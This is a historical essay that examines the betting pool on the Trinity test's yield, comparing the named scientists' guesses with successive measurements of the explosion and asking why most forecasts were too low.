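# The Trinity yield betting pool as evidence about expert forecasts

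## What was bet, and how we know

The Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, was the first explosion of a nuclear weapon. Scientists from the Los Alamos Laboratory, where the United States designed its atomic bombs during the Second World War, detonated the bomb on a bombing range in New Mexico. Shortly beforehand, a number of them had bet on how large the explosion would be. Most of the recorded guesses were too low, some by a very wide margin. I. I. Rabi, a physicist and visiting consultant, won with a guess of 18,000 tons of TNT. The bets provide some evidence about forecasting, because people with inside knowledge of a new technology made numerical predictions that were then checked against a measurement. The strength of that evidence depends first on what they bet, and the record of the bets is sparse.

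The device on the tower was an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives compress a plutonium core until a nuclear chain reaction takes hold. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the bomb project, called it the first full-scale test of a bomb of this type in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Office of the Historian). Los Alamos never tested a complete version of its second design, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later, which fired one piece of uranium into another like a gun. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, explains that the laboratory could do without such a test because its staff had tried every component separately and their experiments with the nuclear material left only a minute chance of a malfunction.

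But enriched uranium was so scarce that the laboratory could not have produced gun bombs in any number. Measurements in July 1944 confirmed that plutonium would go off too early in a gun, which left implosion. Implosion used high explosives in a new way, and Meade (2020), in *Trinity*, gives this as the reason for a proof test. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, gave two more reasons in passages that Carr quotes: the step from theory and partial experiments to a working bomb was enormous, and a failure over enemy territory would lose the element of surprise and might let the enemy recover the plutonium.

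The yield of a nuclear explosion is the total energy it releases, which physicists state as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, so Rabi's number was 18 kt. A fizzle is a nuclear explosion far weaker than its designers intended. In March 1943, while Los Alamos was still under construction, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote on the back of a letter, "What are the probabilities of a fizzle? Of a failure?"

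In his note, Oppenheimer asked for probabilities. If a forecaster states enough of them, other people can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Entrants in the pool instead gave point guesses, which are single numbers with no statement of how sure the forecaster is, so nobody can infer a probability from them.

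The entrants were in effect guessing what share of the plutonium would fission (split, releasing energy) before the bomb blew itself apart. The yield depends on that share, because the chain reaction then stops with much of the plutonium unused. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)*, puts complete fission at about 105 kt. On his scale, a yield of 18 kt means that about 17% of the plutonium fissioned, 4.4 kt means 4%, and 50 kt means 47%. By the same division, a guess of 8 kt implies a little under 8%, and a guess of 300 tons implies about 0.3%. The entrants agreed that fission releases energy but differed over how efficient a first attempt would be.

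### The guesses on record

The best source for the pool is a set of handwritten notes by James B. Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the test. The National Security Archive's *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* reproduces a transcript by the historian James Hershberg, which Wellerstein and William Burr later edited. Conant reached the base camp, ten miles from the bomb, at about eight the evening before the test. After dinner he heard an informal explanation from Oppenheimer, Rabi and two others. Everyone, he wrote, felt confident that the bomb would explode. The pool on its size "ran from 0 (a few pessimists) to 18,000", which was Rabi's number, "and perhaps someone at 50,000". A censor cut several words after that figure, and Wellerstein suspects they concerned the bomb's efficiency. Conant's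 own figure was 4,400 tons, but he "never signed up".

Conant wrote his notes before the result was settled. When he left the site around noon on the 16th, the best estimate was between 10,000 and 15,000 tons, and Rabi still maintained that 18,000 would prove right. Conant therefore could not have fitted his story to a known winner, as people who told it later might have. But his notes are limited evidence, because he was a visitor passing on what he had heard, was plainly unsure about the top of the range, and named no entrant except Rabi.

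The other names come from later accounts. Science Musings (1992), a column on the test, repeats three guesses from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, an undated chapter of a Los Alamos history, gives figures for three entrants, one of them with a caution. Wellerstein lists six people in his footnotes to Conant. Two entrants also left their own recollections. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran the explosives division, described his bet in an undated interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. In *The atomic bomb test for 'Fat Man'*, recorded in December 1996, Hans Bethe recalled the figure he had given as head of the theoretical division.

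| Person | Guess (tons of TNT) | Source | Date of source | Variants and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey, physicist | 0 | Wellerstein | 2012 | Carr, 2021: "supposedly", and "at one point" |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, director | 300 | Science Musings, after Rhodes | 1992 | "Reputedly" 200 in Atomic Archive |
| George Kistiakowsky, chemist | 1,400 | Wellerstein | 2012 | "About one kiloton" in his own recollection, Atomic Heritage Foundation, undated |
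| Hans Bethe, physicist | 8,000 | Bethe | 1996 | Same figure in Science Musings, after Rhodes |
| I. I. Rabi, physicist | 18,000 | Conant's notes, National Security Archive | 17 July 1945 | Same figure in all later accounts |
| Edward Teller, physicist | 45,000 | Science Musings, after Rhodes | 1992 | "Around 45,000" in Atomic Archive; possibly Conant's "someone at 50,000" |

The table omits Conant's guess of 4,400 tons because he never entered the pool. He wrote the figure down himself the same week, which none of the six entrants did with their guesses, as far as these accounts show. But he wrote it down only after he had seen the explosion.

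Rabi's is the only named guess supported by a document from July 1945. The others rest on memory and on books. Wellerstein's numbers for Oppenheimer, Bethe and Teller are the same as those the 1992 column took from Rhodes, so the books may agree only because they repeat one account. Bethe's recollection is first-hand, but he gave it 51 years later, when the figure had long been in print. He also spoke only of what he had "said" the bomb would give and did not mention a pool. Kistiakowsky did mention the pool, and his "about one kiloton" is most likely 1,400 tons rounded off. Ramsey's zero has the weakest support because of Carr's wording, although Conant's reference to a "few pessimists" makes it reasonably certain that somebody took that position.

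The variants matter little. Oppenheimer's two figures differ by 50% and Kistiakowsky's by 40%, but whichever are used, the six guesses stay in the same order and four of them are under 10 kt.

The guesses that nobody recorded are a harder problem. None of these accounts lists the entrants or names anyone beyond the six. Those six are mostly the famous people of Los Alamos, and the zero, the 45,000 and the winning number are the kind of guesses that get retold. According to Atomic Archive, the trend in the pool was "definitely toward the lower numbers", except for Teller, and Conant's range is consistent with that. This is fair support for the claim that most entrants guessed low, but it isn't enough to calculate an average or median for the whole pool, because the table contains only the guesses that survived.

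### The rules, and Rabi's late choice

The stake was a dollar. Science Musings, citing Rhodes, reports that "senior scientists" paid it, and Wellerstein adds that only they could enter. Atomic Archive instead credits the pool to scientists "not directly involved in the test". Oppenheimer and Kistiakowsky bet and were directly involved, but the two accounts could both be true if one group started the pool and another joined it. Conant's remark that he never signed up implies that there was a sign-up sheet or register and that he could have entered.

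No account gives the dates when the pool opened or closed. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which calls it an "informal pool", mentions it after describing two discouraging trials in the last days before the test, in which practice equipment failed or seemed to fail. But the events may not be told in chronological order. Conant mentions the pool in his account of the evening of 15 July, so Rabi had probably chosen his number by then.

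The size of the prize is unknown too. Wellerstein counts five dollars from the other named entrants, plus the dollar Rabi would have got back, and thinks there must have been more entrants. He has also said he would like to know all the guesses, and in particular whether anybody chose 20 kt. Later measurements put the yield above Rabi's 18 kt, so a slightly higher guess could have a claim to the pot.

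Rabi's bet of 18,000 is hardly a forecast if he chose it only because it was still available, so how he came to choose it affects the pool's use as evidence. He was not a member of the Los Alamos staff. He spent most of the war working on radar at MIT and came as a consultant. In every account that explains his bet, he arrived late, but the accounts differ on which numbers were left. According to Atomic Archive, he picked 18,000 "only because all the low numbers had been taken". Meade writes that he "bought the last available number", and Wellerstein also describes it as the only one left.

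The two versions differ in how much choice they leave Rabi. If only the low numbers had gone, he could still choose among the high ones, and he may have used some judgment in settling on 18,000 over 30,000 or 60,000. If one number remained, his only decision was whether to pay a dollar. The second version also requires a fixed menu of numbers, each open to one person, and no account describes one. Wellerstein finds it odd that 18 kt should have been the only figure left, given how scattered the other known guesses are. Conant's notes are also hard to reconcile with this version, because they put "a few pessimists" at zero, which suggests that several people could hold the same number, unless he was loosely including guesses close to zero.

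None of the three accounts quotes Rabi. Conant, who stood near him during the test, did not mention a late arrival or a shortage of numbers. He did record that, within minutes of the flash, people were repeating Rabi's judgment that the yield was at least 15,000 tons. Rabi had seen the explosion by then, so his confidence doesn't show how he had chosen his bet. The safest reading is that he came late and bet higher because many of the low numbers were taken, but it remains unclear whether he had any choice of number.

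### Two other bets

Accounts of the pool often mention two other wagers from the same days, neither of which was a guess at the yield. The first was between Kistiakowsky and Oppenheimer. On 14 July the laboratory fired a full-scale copy of the bomb without plutonium, and the first reading of the data suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Bethe rechecked the data and concluded that the real test would most likely succeed. Meanwhile, as Carr tells it, Kistiakowsky tried to calm his exhausted director by betting a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion charge would work. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Kistiakowsky said he had staked six or seven hundred dollars that the explosives would work and "some nuclear reaction" would follow. After the blast he slapped Oppenheimer on the back and asked for his money. Oppenheimer didn't have it with him and later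 paid with a signed ten-dollar bill.

Unlike the pool, this bet had odds. Someone who risks $600 to win $10 comes out ahead on average only if the chance of winning is above 600/610, or about 98%. Taken literally, then, Kistiakowsky was almost certain that the bomb would work, the question that troubled Oppenheimer. In the pool, Kistiakowsky guessed a yield of little more than a kiloton, which is consistent with the bet because he trusted his explosives but expected only a modest reaction. However, he made the offer to steady a colleague, so the odds may not reflect his real estimate. Oppenheimer's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of what he believed. According to Atomic Archive, he bet that the bomb "wouldn't work at all", but he need not have despaired of it to do so, since at those odds the bet was worth taking for anyone who saw a 2% chance of failure.

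The second wager was a joke by Enrico Fermi, who offered bets on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and, in some versions of the story, whether it would then destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Some retellings confuse this wager with the pool. Futility Closet's *Hooray* (2006) lists a dud, the loss of New Mexico and the burning of the planet as possibilities in observers' betting pools, then immediately names Rabi as the winner.

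The fear behind the joke dated from 1942, when Teller asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Bethe calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later showed in detail why it could not happen. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test and that Fermi, who did not believe in the danger either, only wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe thought a few people might have taken the bet.

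In the Atomic Heritage Foundation material, Hershberg says the physicists put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at about three in ten million. That looks like a number Horgan traces to a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project. Bethe said the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton. There was at least some joking about the risk on the morning of the test. Conant's notes mention it without naming Fermi, and for an instant after the flash Conant thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind. He was worried about a fizzle, because he had helped design one of the bomb's components and was not sure it would work.

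## Scoring the guesses against the measured yield

The pool's scores depend on the estimate of Trinity's yield, which has changed several times since the morning of the test. Five or ten minutes after the explosion, Oppenheimer told the group at base camp that it had been equivalent to 2,100 tons of TNT. Conant's notes, in the National Security Archive transcript, record great skepticism. Somebody had converted the first blast reading incorrectly, and the corrected figure was 7,000 tons. Conant blamed Oppenheimer for the mistake, though Wellerstein doubts that Oppenheimer did the calculation himself.

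Fermi, who was also at the camp, made his own estimate by dropping small pieces of paper from about six feet up before, during and after the blast wave passed. There was no wind, so he could see how far the wave carried the pieces that were falling as it went by. They shifted about two and a half metres, which he took to be the effect of 10,000 tons of TNT.

Fermi left no calculation, but *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a plausible one. It assumes that the outward-pushing part of the wave was about 500 metres thick and travelled at the speed of sound, 340 metres per second, and that the air in it slowed steadily from a peak speed to rest. A shift of 2.5 metres then implies a peak air speed of 2 × 2.5 × 340 / 500, or 3.4 metres per second. A wave of that strength, spread over a hemisphere ten miles in radius, carries about 1.5 kt of energy. By a wartime formula that Fermi probably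 knew, only about 15% of the original energy would remain in the wave at that distance, which gives a yield of 1.5 / 0.15, or 10 kt.

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, could at first judge the yield only from the brightness of the fireball. In *Initial Report by Sir James Chadwick*, sent to London that day, Chadwick (1945) estimated that the explosion was equivalent to more than 1,000 tons and possibly several thousand. He then added a "very rough" estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 tons, the same range that Conant heard before leaving at noon. Either Bethe, who guessed 8,000 tons, or Rabi, who guessed 18,000, could still have won the pool, because the midpoint between their guesses, 13,000, fell within that range.

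### Blast and total energy

Most of the early measurements were of blast, which carried only part of the energy. Hoogterp's *July 16th Nuclear Explosion* describes one of the better methods. His team set out 52 boxes with holes of different sizes, covered in aluminium foil. Foil bursts at a lower pressure over a wide hole than over a narrow one, so the smallest burst hole in each box gave a range for the peak pressure. Hoogterp then compared the results with those from the rehearsal on 7 May, when the laboratory set off 108 tons of conventional explosive. A given pressure reached about four and a half times as far in July as in May. The energy needed to produce the same pressure grows with the cube of the distance, and 4.5³ × 108 is about 9,800 tons. Hoogterp's own figure was 9,900 tons.

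Bainbridge's official report on the test, *Trinity* (1976), lists that result alongside one of 10,000 tons from the speed of the shock wave, each with an uncertainty of 1,000 tons. The two results agree closely, but the report also gives the total energy as 18,600 tons from chemical analysis of the debris and 19,000 from one photographic method.

Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, accounts for the difference. He put the total at 21,000 to 24,000 tons, made up of 10,500 to 13,500 tons of blast, 2,500 of light and 8,000 of waste heat, half of which went into the air and half into the ground. He added that if the bomb had gone off 1,800 feet up, most of the heat lost to the ground would have become blast instead. A pressure gauge doesn't measure light or waste heat. Fermi's scraps of paper didn't register the radiated energy either, which is why Katz treats the 10 kt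 as a lower bound. Fermi had written only of the TNT that would produce the same blast, so the National Security Archive (2024) is harsh in calling his estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The physicists made this distinction before the test, not afterwards to defend a high figure. About a week after the test, Chadwick (1945) put the blast at 10,000 to 12,000 tons and remarked that he and his colleagues had always expected the shock wave to carry considerably less energy than the bomb released.

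The winner of the pool depends on whether the guesses are scored against the blast alone or the total yield. On blast alone, Bethe beats Rabi, because a result of 10,000 tons is 2,000 from Bethe's guess and 8,000 from Rabi's. Conant described the bet as a pool on "the size of the explosion", which could mean either quantity. The total is the fairer standard because it is what the physicists were estimating when they estimated the bomb's efficiency, and the accounts that name Rabi as the winner use it.

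### From 18.6 to 24.8 kilotons

The first official figure for the total yield came from radiochemistry, the chemical analysis of radioactive material. The method counts fissions, so it does not depend on how the energy was later divided. Hanson and Oldham (2021) describe in *Weapons Radiochemistry* how Herbert Anderson and Nathan Sugarman carried out the work. Four hours after the explosion, a lead-lined tank set off for the crater but had to turn back about 100 yards short because of radiation. It reached the centre on a second run that evening. Another tank fired rockets on cables into the crater and pulled them back with soil inside.

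In each sample the chemists measured the fission fragments and the plutonium that had not fissioned. They calculated the efficiency by dividing the number of fissions by the sum of fissions and leftover plutonium atoms. They then multiplied the efficiency by the energy of complete fission, which gave a yield of 18,600 tons. The sampling was the weak point, because fragments and plutonium do not condense out of a fireball in the same proportions everywhere. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) puts the resulting variation between samples at about 20%.

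In 1963 Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission raised the official yield to 21 kt (Hutterer 2022, *Revising Trinity*). The official publications cite no source for the change. Selby and colleagues used internal memos to trace it to Charles Browne, then head of the radiochemistry group, who reinterpreted the 1945 data using two similar explosions at Bikini atoll in 1946. They are uneasy about his use of the Bikini tests, which differed from Trinity in location and height of burst. Malik (1985), in *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, gives the higher figure some support by putting the Nagasaki bomb, which was of the same type, at 21 kt to within 10%, but he too relied on data from other tests. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* still gives the older value of 19 kt.

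Nobody could repeat the 1945 analysis, because the most useful fragments decay within days or months. Selby and colleagues instead measured the stable molybdenum left by two of those fragments, zirconium-95 and zirconium-97. Where the zirconium was trapped in trinitite, the glass that formed from melted desert sand, the molybdenum is still there. It shifts the natural proportions of that element by a few hundredths of a percent, which modern mass spectrometers can detect. Zirconium condenses much as plutonium does, so the ratio between the two in a piece of glass is a good estimate of the ratio in the whole explosion. From thirteen samples, the team calculated a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kt and proposed replacing the official value with it.

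In 2024 the National Security Archive still gave 21 kt as the Department of Energy's estimate and described 24.8 kt as an unofficial assessment. If 21 kt is uncertain by 10%, as Selby and colleagues assume, the ranges of the two estimates overlap. The 24.8 kt figure is better supported because it rests on one consistent set of measurements from the Trinity debris.

Taken at face value, a more recent study would make Bethe's 8 kt the nearest guess. For *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) bought four pieces of trinitite from a mineral dealer and measured the gamma rays from caesium-137, a long-lived fission fragment, and from leftover plutonium. The samples gave yields of 9.9, 10.5, 9.2 and 6.9 kt, averaging 9.1 ± 4.5 kt.

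Norman and colleagues do not claim that the accepted yield is wrong, however. They state that their result is too low because they assumed that equal fractions of the caesium and the plutonium ended up in the glass, although caesium is much more volatile. Most caesium-137 also forms late, from gases that would have escaped before the glass hardened. They therefore counted only the caesium that fission produces directly, an amount physicists know only to within 36%. Two studies in the 1990s also relied on caesium, with cruder assumptions about how the debris had spread, and arrived at wrong yields of 13 kt and 40 kt.

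They interpret 9.1 kt as the yield from fission in the plutonium core alone. A layer of natural uranium surrounded the core, and they cite an earlier model in which the core supplied about 14.5 kt of a 21 kt total and the uranium the other 6.5 kt. The agreement is loose, because 14.5 kt lies slightly above their range. The pool was on the yield of the whole explosion, so a figure for the core cannot make Bethe the winner. The model's 14.5 kt is also closer to Rabi's guess than to Bethe's.

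### The scores

The factor error of a guess is how many times too low or too high it was, calculated by dividing the larger of the guess and the yield by the smaller. A perfect guess scores 1. The table gives the factor error of each guess against the three serious estimates of the yield, and the last column gives its absolute difference from 21 kt.

| Entrant | Guess (kt) | Factor error at 18.6 kt | At 21 kt | At 24.8 kt | Distance from 21 kt |
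|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 21 |
| Oppenheimer | 0.3 | 62 too low | 70 too low | 83 too low | 20.7 |
| Kistiakowsky | 1.4 | 13 too low | 15 too low | 18 too low | 19.6 |
| Bethe | 8 | 2.3 too low | 2.6 too low | 3.1 too low | 13 |
| Rabi | 18 | 1.03 too low | 1.2 too low | 1.4 too low | 3 |
| Teller | 45 | 2.4 too high | 2.1 too high | 1.8 too high | 24 |

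Rabi has the best score in every column, but the revisions to the yield estimate have steadily worsened his score and improved Teller's. By absolute error, Teller's guess would be closer than Rabi's only if the yield were above 31.5 kt, the midpoint of their guesses. By factor error, the threshold is about 28.5 kt, where both guesses would be wrong by the same multiple. Even at 26.8 kt, the upper end of the 2021 estimate, Rabi's guess is closer on both measures.

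The two measures rank the guesses differently below first place. Teller comes second by factor error at 21 kt, ahead of Bethe, but last by distance, behind even Ramsey's zero. A low guess can never miss by more than the yield itself, while a high guess can miss by any amount. Distance therefore favors low guesses and puts Oppenheimer's 300 tons almost level with Kistiakowsky's 1,400, though the second is nearly five times the first. Factor error is more informative for guesses that differ by multiples. It fails only for a guess of zero, because no multiple of zero equals 21.

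Hanson and Oldham quote a 1986 interview in which Anderson recalled that the explosion was much more powerful than anybody had expected. Teller's entry was an exception, but the other five named entrants all guessed too low, and four of them guessed less than half the measured yield.

### The centre of the six guesses

People who use the pool as evidence about experts in general want a single figure for the group, but their conclusion depends on whether they use the median or the mean. The median of the six guesses is 4.7 kt, halfway between the middle two, 1.4 and 8 kt. The mean is 12.1 kt.

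The median guess is below the measured yield of 21 kt by a factor of 4.5, but the mean is below it by a factor of only 1.7. A writer can use the median to report that the experts missed by a wide margin, or the mean to report that the group did better than any of its members except Rabi, and the arithmetic is correct in either case.

The mean looks good largely because of Teller, whose 45 kt makes up 62% of the total. Without his guess, the mean drops to 5.5 kt. The median is not much more stable, because there are so few guesses. Excluding Rabi's, on the ground that he came late and took what remained, lowers the median from 4.7 to 1.4 kt but the mean only to 10.9 kt. The median better describes what a typical named entrant expected, and it happens to be close to the 4,000 tons that Bainbridge's report gives as the planners' most probable value.

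Neither number describes the whole pool, because the six are the memorable entries and the missing ones could change both figures. If four more entrants had each guessed 2 kt, which would fit the reported trend towards low numbers, the median would be 2 kt and the mean 8.1 kt. Adding one guess of 60 kt to the six instead would raise both. Error bars on the six would not solve this, since they assume that the known entries are a random sample of the pool.

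### Calibration and the rules of the pool

These errors don't show that the Los Alamos physicists were overconfident or badly calibrated, because each guess was a single number with no range attached. Bethe could have written 8 kt whether he was 90% sure that the yield would lie between 5 and 12 kt or 90% sure that it would lie between 0.5 and 40 kt. The result of 21 kt should have shaken him if he held the narrower range, but it would have been no great surprise if he held the wider one.

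Stated ranges would have helped, but not enough, because Trinity happened only once. The result would not have shown that someone who gave a 20% chance to a yield above 15 kt was wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The six entrants' guesses were also not six independent trials, because they all concerned the same bomb, and one shared mistake about how it would behave could have lowered most of them.

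A number entered in the pool may not have been the entrant's best estimate. If each number could be taken only once, which is uncertain, latecomers whose preferred number was gone had to choose another. The more people agreed, the further some of them would have had to move from their estimates. The range of entries, from 300 to 45,000 tons (a factor of 150), may therefore overstate how much the physicists disagreed.

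A prize for the closest guess has a similar effect even when numbers can be shared. Suppose an entrant expected 7 kt and saw 1.4, 8 and 45 already on the sheet. A bet on 7 would win only for yields between 4.2 and 7.5 kt, because outside that range another guess is closer. A bet on 9 would win for yields between 8.5 and 27 kt. Unless he was very sure of 7, he should have bet on 9 or higher. Rabi's 18 was also between 8 and 45, and would win for any yield between 13 and 31.5 kt, regardless of what he thought of the physics.

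The guess of zero is the clearest case. Because Oppenheimer had guessed 300 tons, zero would win only if the yield was below 150 tons, so in practice it was a bet on failure. A physicist who gave failure a 30% chance, and otherwise expected a yield between 1 and 40 kt, could sensibly choose zero while believing that the bomb would probably work. With only one dollar at stake, few people may have bothered with such reasoning, and some entries were perhaps jokes or gestures, though nobody recorded which.

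## Why most of the guesses were too low

The rules of the pool cannot explain all the low guesses, because the laboratory's official forecasts, which had no prize attached, were low too. The Theoretical Division, which Bethe headed, made its last forecast before the test in its June 1945 progress report. It predicted a yield of 5 to 13 kt, and the measured yield was about 21 kt. Bethe's own guess of 8 kt was inside the predicted range. Ramsey, Oppenheimer and Kistiakowsky guessed below it, and only Rabi and Teller guessed above it.

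The people who planned the test worked with other figures, most of which Bainbridge's official report gives.

| Date | Figure (tons of TNT) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1944 | 200 to 10,000 | First systematic test plan, by L. Fussell and Bainbridge |
| 7 May 1945 | 4,000 to 5,000 | Scaling the rehearsal with conventional explosive |
| June 1945 | 5,000 to 13,000 | Theoretical Division's prediction |
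| 10 July 1945 | 100 to 10,000, most probably 4,000 | Test plans |
| Before the test, undated | Up to 20,000 | Safety of people and structures |

The safety limit is 200,000 tons in the scanned text of Bainbridge's report but 20,000 tons on Atomic Archive. The larger number is probably a scanning error, since complete fission of the plutonium would have released only about 105,000 tons.

The ranges differ partly because people used them for different purposes. The theorists were predicting how efficient the bomb would be. The test planners also wanted useful measurements if the bomb partially failed, so their range had to start much lower. For safety, they needed an upper limit, not a best estimate.

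The "most probable" 4,000 tons is harder to explain, because it is below the bottom of the theorists' range. Bainbridge does not say who chose it. The planners had already used 4,000 to 5,000 tons for the May rehearsal, so the July figure may be an old one nobody had updated. It was probably not independent of the theorists' opinions. Bainbridge (1976), in *Preparations for the July 16 Test*, names Victor Weisskopf first among the people whose predictions shaped the test, and he also ran the Theoretical Division's efficiency group.

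General Groves remembered even lower expectations. Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025) reprints a passage from his memoir about Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel meant to save the plutonium if the test failed. Groves wrote that by the time of the test, people on the project were reasonably certain of a fair-sized explosion, and that even one "as low as 250 tons, as many of our scientists were predicting", would have made the vessel an added danger.

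Groves named none of these scientists, and he may have been thinking of an earlier period, because the planners gave up the plan to use Jumbo in March 1945. Bainbridge's report discusses yields of 100 to 300 tons as the range in which flying pieces of Jumbo would threaten people and equipment. Groves's 250 tons could therefore come from the argument over Jumbo rather than from anybody's forecast for July. However, at least one senior scientist did name a figure of that size, since Oppenheimer guessed 200 or 300 tons.

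### What the theorists left out

The theorists could check parts of their work against experiments, but they could not test their theory of efficiency as a whole until a bomb exploded. They had to estimate how fast the chain reaction would multiply before the core flew apart, and they made some pessimistic assumptions. Pessimistic assumptions compound, so three that each lower the estimate by 20% together lower it by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

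The theorists also left the effect of radiation out of their final prediction because they could not calculate it reliably. The exploding material gives off intense radiation, which changes the course of the explosion. By the summer of 1945 the theorists understood this in outline and knew that it might make the bomb far more efficient than they were predicting, but their range still stopped at 13 kt.

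Meanwhile, the refinements they could calculate lowered the forecast. Allowing for how the material heated up during the implosion slightly reduced the predicted efficiency. Some experiments showed less compression than the theory predicted, which led to another small reduction. The forecast therefore included several reasons for a smaller yield but omitted an important reason for a larger one.

After the test, the theorists repeated the calculation using the multiplication rate measured at Trinity and dropped some of the pessimistic assumptions. They got about 17 kt, close to the yield they then accepted. The match may have been partly luck, because they were still ignoring radiation. But it suggests that much of the original error came from caution about quantities they already knew were uncertain, rather than from a basic mistake about how the bomb worked.

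### The entrants' reasons

Bethe based his guess on his division's work. He said in 1996 that Robert Serber had calculated 8 kt, and that one of Serber's "young men" had calculated that the bomb might yield 20 kt. "I believed the authority, I believed Serber," he said. Some retellings name Emilio Segrè as the authority, but the transcript of the recording has Serber's name each time. Serber is also more likely because he led a group of theorists under Bethe, while Segrè led an experimental group in another division.

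If Bethe remembered correctly, somebody in his own division had produced nearly the right answer, and he set it aside because a more senior colleague disagreed. That may have been reasonable, since a division head choosing between conflicting calculations will often do well to trust the more experienced person. Bethe did not explain how the two men reached their figures, and he may have remembered the younger man's as closer to the result than it was.

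Even so, some predictions were high. At least one, Teller's, exceeded the early estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 tons, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* wrongly describes as higher than anyone had predicted.

Kistiakowsky said in his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. He also complained that the physicists felt superior to the chemists in his division, so some professional rivalry may have influenced his bet. He was right that the calculations were unreliable, but he assumed that they were too high when they could also have been too low. His guess of little more than a kiloton was much further from the result than the forecast he rejected.

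We don't know why Ramsey, Oppenheimer and Teller guessed as they did, because the accounts that report their guesses give no reasons. In early 1944 the laboratory had asked Ramsey to work out how to recover the plutonium from a test, so he had certainly thought about failure, but that does not explain a bet of zero seventeen months later. Carr suggests that Jumbo, standing 800 yards from the tower, must have reduced both Ramsey's and Oppenheimer's confidence. This is a guess, and Carr quotes neither man in support of it.

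Teller's position in the laboratory may help explain his guess of 45 kt. His group had left the Theoretical Division in June 1944 to study a hydrogen bomb, for which it considered yields of about ten million tons. He was therefore less bound to the division's forecast than Bethe was, and 45 kt may not have seemed large to him. But he could equally have wanted a number nobody else would choose.

### Would it work, and how well?

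Scientists at Los Alamos were unsure whether the bomb would explode and, if it did, how large the explosion would be. Hutterer separates these doubts, reporting that some scientists predicted less than a kiloton, some predicted as much as 45, and some wondered whether the bomb would work. An entrant in the pool had to express both doubts in one number.

Suppose a physicist accepted the theorists' range of 5 to 13 kt for a working bomb, with a midpoint of 9 kt, but thought there was an even chance that the bomb would produce almost nothing. His average expectation would be half of 9 kt, or 4.5 kt, even though he expected either a failure or a yield above 5 kt. Someone who saw only the 4.5 kt figure would conclude that he had underestimated the power of a working bomb by more than he really had.

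The scientists had good reasons to fear failure. No one had ever set off an implosion bomb, and no smaller experiment could reproduce the conditions inside one. The CDC's draft history, *The Trinity Test*, quotes a 1944 memorandum in which Oppenheimer and Kistiakowsky warned that without accurate test data they would have to plan the bomb's use "substantially blindly". Shortly before the test, Bethe briefed the staff on what they did and did not know about the bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Frederick Reines, a physicist in the audience, recalled leaving utterly dejected, feeling that "we didn't know anything".

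Calculations before the test put the chance of a less than optimal explosion at more than 10%, even if every mechanical and electrical part worked. A risk of about that size is too small to explain the lowest guesses. A 10% chance of getting nothing lowers an expected yield of 9 kt only to 8.1 kt. Oppenheimer would have had to think failure was about 97% likely to get from 9 kt down to his guess of 300 tons by averaging alone. That is possible, but more plausibly he also expected a low yield from a bomb that worked, or did not intend his guess as a serious estimate.

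Kistiakowsky's two bets show most clearly the difference between doubting that the bomb would work and expecting a small yield. He bet heavily that it would work, so his low guess in the pool can hardly have come from fear of a complete failure. He said he did not expect "much of a reaction". Bethe's guess of 8 kt was also a prediction about a working bomb, although he privately worried about a fizzle. Ramsey's guess of zero was a bet on failure, so it doesn't show how powerful he thought a successful bomb would be.

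### The trial implosion

The most alarming news came from a trial implosion on 14 July, two days before the test. Magnetic measurements seemed to show that the implosion was too weak or too uneven to set off the bomb. Norris Bradbury, who was responsible for assembling the bomb, recalled in a 1985 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Norris Bradbury's Interview*) that Oppenheimer wondered whether to call off the test and asked for his opinion. Bradbury told him that the result contradicted everything they had learned from their other experiments and that he could not believe it.

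The trial was weaker evidence than it first appeared. Bradbury and Kistiakowsky had kept the best explosive blocks for the real bomb and handed over the rest for the trial, so a poor implosion there would not have proved that the bomb would fail. Bethe then worked through the night on the data and found that the measurements were consistent with a perfect implosion, because the method could not distinguish a good implosion from a bad one. His finding removed a reason to expect failure but was not evidence that the yield would be large.

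Bradbury remembered the explanation as coming only after Trinity, though he acknowledged that others said Bethe had found it before then. Carr's account, in which Bethe reviewed the data in the hours after the trial, is more reliable, because Bradbury was speaking forty years later and placed the trial one to three weeks before Trinity. His recollection is still useful evidence of how seriously Oppenheimer took the trial's result.

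The trial may have lowered some of the entries in the pool, but the bets are undated, so there is no way to tell which were placed between the bad news and Bethe's correction. The trial cannot be the main cause of the low expectations, because the Theoretical Division had already made its forecast in June and Bainbridge's figure of 4,000 tons dates from 10 July.

Many people at Los Alamos had also found reasons to expect a low yield, to protect themselves from disappointment. This would have lowered guesses even among people who had no technical objection to the higher figures. The effect is hard to measure, though, and the theorists' forecast would have been too low without it.

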